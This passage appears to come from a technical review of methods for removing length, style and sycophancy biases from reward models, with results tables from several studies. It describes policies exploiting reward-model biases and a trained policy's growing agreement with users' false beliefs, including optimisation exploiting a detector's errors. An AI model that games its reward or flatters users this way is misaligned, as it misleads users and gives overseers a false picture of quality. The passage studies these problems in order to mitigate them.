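Subtracting the whole correlation makes the full guide score lower than the answer that leaves out a step. This correction in effect compares each answer with the average answer of the same length, and 300 extra words usually improve an answer by 0.6. The guide's extra words improve it by slightly less than that, so it scores lower even though it is better. The right deduction is 0.4, but the developer can't find that number without evidence about quality.

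### Separating length from quality during training

An early approach was to train a second model alongside the reward model to capture the bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paired a main reward model of 7 billion parameters with a small one of 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input. The noise blurs the meaning of the words, so the small model would learn little more than crude patterns such as length. Training fits the two models' combined output to the raters' choices, a technique called a product of experts. If the small model already accounts for the raters' preference for longer answers, learning it in the main model too barely improves the fit. After training, the team discarded the small model and used the main one to train policies.

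The separation was incomplete. The correlation between scores and answer length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one version of the reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 in another. In one test, the resulting policy's answers were 15% shorter than a normally trained policy's, but still 14% longer than the starting model's.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length, that share the same internal features. Training fits the sum of the two heads to the raters' choices. One penalty pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one, and a second encourages the two heads to use different features. The developer then drops the length head. The researchers trained the model on about 22,000 comparisons and tested it on a separate set in which raters had preferred the longer answer 66% of the time.

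| Accuracy on | Ordinary reward model | Quality head alone |
|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Pairs where raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

A small loss of overall accuracy is expected, because the test labels reflect the raters' preference for longer answers. The quality head's scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.03), but the accuracy figures imply that it still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model.

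Both results can be true because the researchers measured the correlation across answers to many prompts. For example, greetings might get short answers with high scores, while recipe requests get long answers with middling scores. The overall correlation could then be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same recipe request always scored higher. Best-of-n selection and policy training compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more.

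### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had used rewritten pairs to show that reward models score jargon and vagueness highly, also used rewriting to try to reduce these biases. They took training comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference, so the feature appeared only in the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these comparisons and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

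This training reduced the share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Conflict with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but by only 3.4 points for length. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

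Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these two increases to overcorrection. The models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers less often, so they had not overvalued either feature. Training still taught them to penalize both, because the answer with the feature lost in every new comparison. Adding the feature to the winner in half of the new comparisons might have taught the models to ignore it instead. But if lists make some answers easier to follow, a reward model that ignores lists would also misjudge those answers.

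### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining takes new data and computing time. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, avoid both by correcting the scores afterwards:

1. Score a large batch of answers with the reward model.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of answers of about that length, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Subtract that average from the score of each answer of that length.

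Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones. In the radiator example, longer answers are better on average, but the method would still subtract the full 0.6.

Correcting for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. A version of the correction that first deducts a fixed amount per character raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, though the worst-affected model lost about one point.

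Corrections look less effective in a test that varies style separately from correctness. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared several corrections, including their own method, CIRM, on RM-Bench, the benchmark in which style favours the right answer, the wrong one or neither. They used two public reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion).

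| Reward model and correction | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, fixed deduction per character | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, method of Huang and colleagues | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
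| FsfairX, fixed deduction per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, method of Huang and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Huang and colleagues' method made GRM almost equally accurate in all three conditions, as an unbiased model would be. But it reversed the bias in FsfairX, which became 20 points more accurate when style favoured the wrong answer than when it favoured the right one. FsfairX's average accuracy was 71.3% both before and after the correction, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed both the original bias and its reversal. *One Bias After Another* offers the possible reason that such corrections usually rely on a statistic pooled over many prompts, so they may not work for choosing among answers to a single prompt.

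CIRM adjusts neurons inside the reward model. Shinoda and colleagues used 500 comparisons to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with one of five attributes: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity so that they no longer respond to the attribute.

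Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM does not lose accuracy, as other methods do, when style favours the right answer. But it removes little of the bias. The gap between the easiest and hardest conditions shrank only from 41 to 39 points in GRM and grew from 39 to 40 in FsfairX.

### Removing a direction

The correction in *One Bias After Another* starts from pairs of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, one concise and one padded. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The difference between the average list for padded solutions and the average for concise ones defines a direction, p, scaled to length one. The method then removes part or all of what lies along that direction from every new answer:

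$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The removal strength α is normally 1, which means complete removal. Because both versions of each solution are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness.

The same procedure corrected opposite errors. In the older model that favoured long answers, it reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, from 0.61 to 0.07. In a recent model that marked down long correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Each reward model also chose among 64 solutions to the same mathematics problem. The procedure reduced the average strength of the correlation within each problem from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of chosen solutions that were correct from 62.1% to 62.8%.

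General accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on average. The researchers classed this as no meaningful loss, but their threshold for a meaningful loss was five points.

A separate test on stated confidence shows that full removal can go too far. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model preferred. They measured the correlation between the preferred level and whether the model could pick out the correct answer in the first place. In the Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but a removal strength of 1.5 reduced it to 0.01. In the Llama-based model, half strength left the correlation at 0.35 and full strength reduced it to 0.13. Some of that model's response to confidence was evidently informative, and full removal destroyed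 much of it.

Agreement with the user was even harder to remove. The researchers could not make the models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones or causing some other loss. They conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals in the models' representations.

BiasReducer, a method by Liu and colleagues, changes only the reward model's final layer, which turns the representation into a score. The researchers first list attributes such as length, formatting, hedging and agreement. The method learns how each attribute appears in the representation from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites, then reduces the final layer's dependence on it. For each attribute, it uses the correction strength that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference labels within a fixed limit. On a new dataset,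 it applies the corrections for the attributes that affect scores most.

| Average accuracy of five reward models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Style conflicts from Chatbot Arena | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The first of these gains is hard to interpret because, when style always favours the wrong answer, a reward model that penalises style does better than an unbiased one. Huang and colleagues' method reached 80% in the same condition with FsfairX by reversing the bias.

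The limit on how much accuracy the reward model can lose gives some protection against reversing the bias, but accuracy here means agreement with ordinary preference labels. If raters share the bias, removing all of it lowers that agreement, so the limit may stop the correction before the bias is gone.

### A penalty on agreement

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change what the policy maximises. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy. They require that the trained policy agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

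Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 6 states that exactly one such policy exists, and that training with the reward r − λA produces it. In the notation used here,

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=0\big]}\right\}$$

The two averages are taken over the starting model's agreeing answers and its correcting answers. If ordinary training would not increase agreement, λ is zero and the reward is unchanged.

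In the earlier example where raters preferred agreeing answers at odds of 1.5 to 1, λ is log 1.5, or 0.41, for every β. When β is 0.2, ordinary training raises agreement from 20% to 65%, while training with the penalty keeps it at 20%. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting model.

The penalty needed can also depend on optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, where a few charming agreeing answers score highly but correcting answers score higher on average, no penalty is needed when β is 2. As β falls and the pressure increases, the required penalty rises to 0.17 when β is 1, 1.03 when β is 0.5 and 1.90 when β is 0.2. A penalty set under light pressure would therefore be too small if the developer then trained harder.

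Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with one λ for all prompts, which prevents agreement from rising on average.

Both versions require the developer to know during training whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it. If the developer doesn't know whether the belief is false, the penalty would also punish agreement with true beliefs. A language model, a small classifier or a probe could detect agreement, but answers can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's errors.

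Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten and the penalty stays at 0.41. Agreement then rises from 20% to 29% when β is 0.2. When β is 0.1, it rises to 62%, and most of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

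### Finding the right amount to subtract

In the radiator example, the developer can use trusted labels to learn that 0.4 of the 0.6 is undeserved. Suppose experts compare ordinary pairs of answers that differ in length by about 200 words. The developer keeps the reward model's score differences fixed and finds the deduction per 100 words that best predicts the experts' choices. If the scores are otherwise accurate, the deduction is the only number to estimate, and about 500 comparisons would usually determine it to within 0.1.

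Pairs of answers known to be equally good can serve the same purpose, because any consistent difference in their scores is an error. The padded mathematics solutions are close to such pairs, but we know only that both versions are correct, not that they are equally good. A deduction estimated from mathematics may be wrong for medical advice, where a longer answer may contain a warning that the patient needs.

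Bharadwaj and colleagues used ordinary raters' choices on rewritten pairs as their standard. Correcting a reward model to match that standard can remove only the credit it gives beyond what the raters give, so the raters' own 0.4 stays in the scores.

How much credit an answer should get for length can also vary from one request to the next. *CoLD* (2025) summarises Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them according to the request. A long answer could then get credit for its length when the user asks for a full tutorial, but not when the user asks a yes-or-no question. The developer would need evidence of how useful length is for each kind of request.

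### Biases nobody has named

To subtract a bias, developers need a way to measure it or produce examples of it. If nobody has identified the feature involved, they can't plot scores against it, write pairs that differ in it or find its direction in the model. CIRM covers five attributes, and BiasReducer selects from a list that its developers wrote. Neither included reward models' bias toward the writing style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* describes this bias as newly identified and likely to be hard to remove, because style is entangled with content.

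The method of Shen and colleagues is a partial exception because its small model isn't designed specifically to detect length. It can learn any crude pattern that predicts raters' choices. However, some of those patterns may be useful, and the small model would probably not detect a bias that requires understanding to recognize, such as agreement with a belief the user only implies.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search for biases. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and keeps those that seem unrelated to the quality of the answer. It then adds each suspected feature to rejected answers and retrains the reward model on the edited answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. This could reveal biases nobody had thought to test for, but a person or a model still has to decide which features are unrelated to quality. A judge that shares the raters' preference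 for confident answers might treat confidence as a sign of quality and leave that bias in the reward model.
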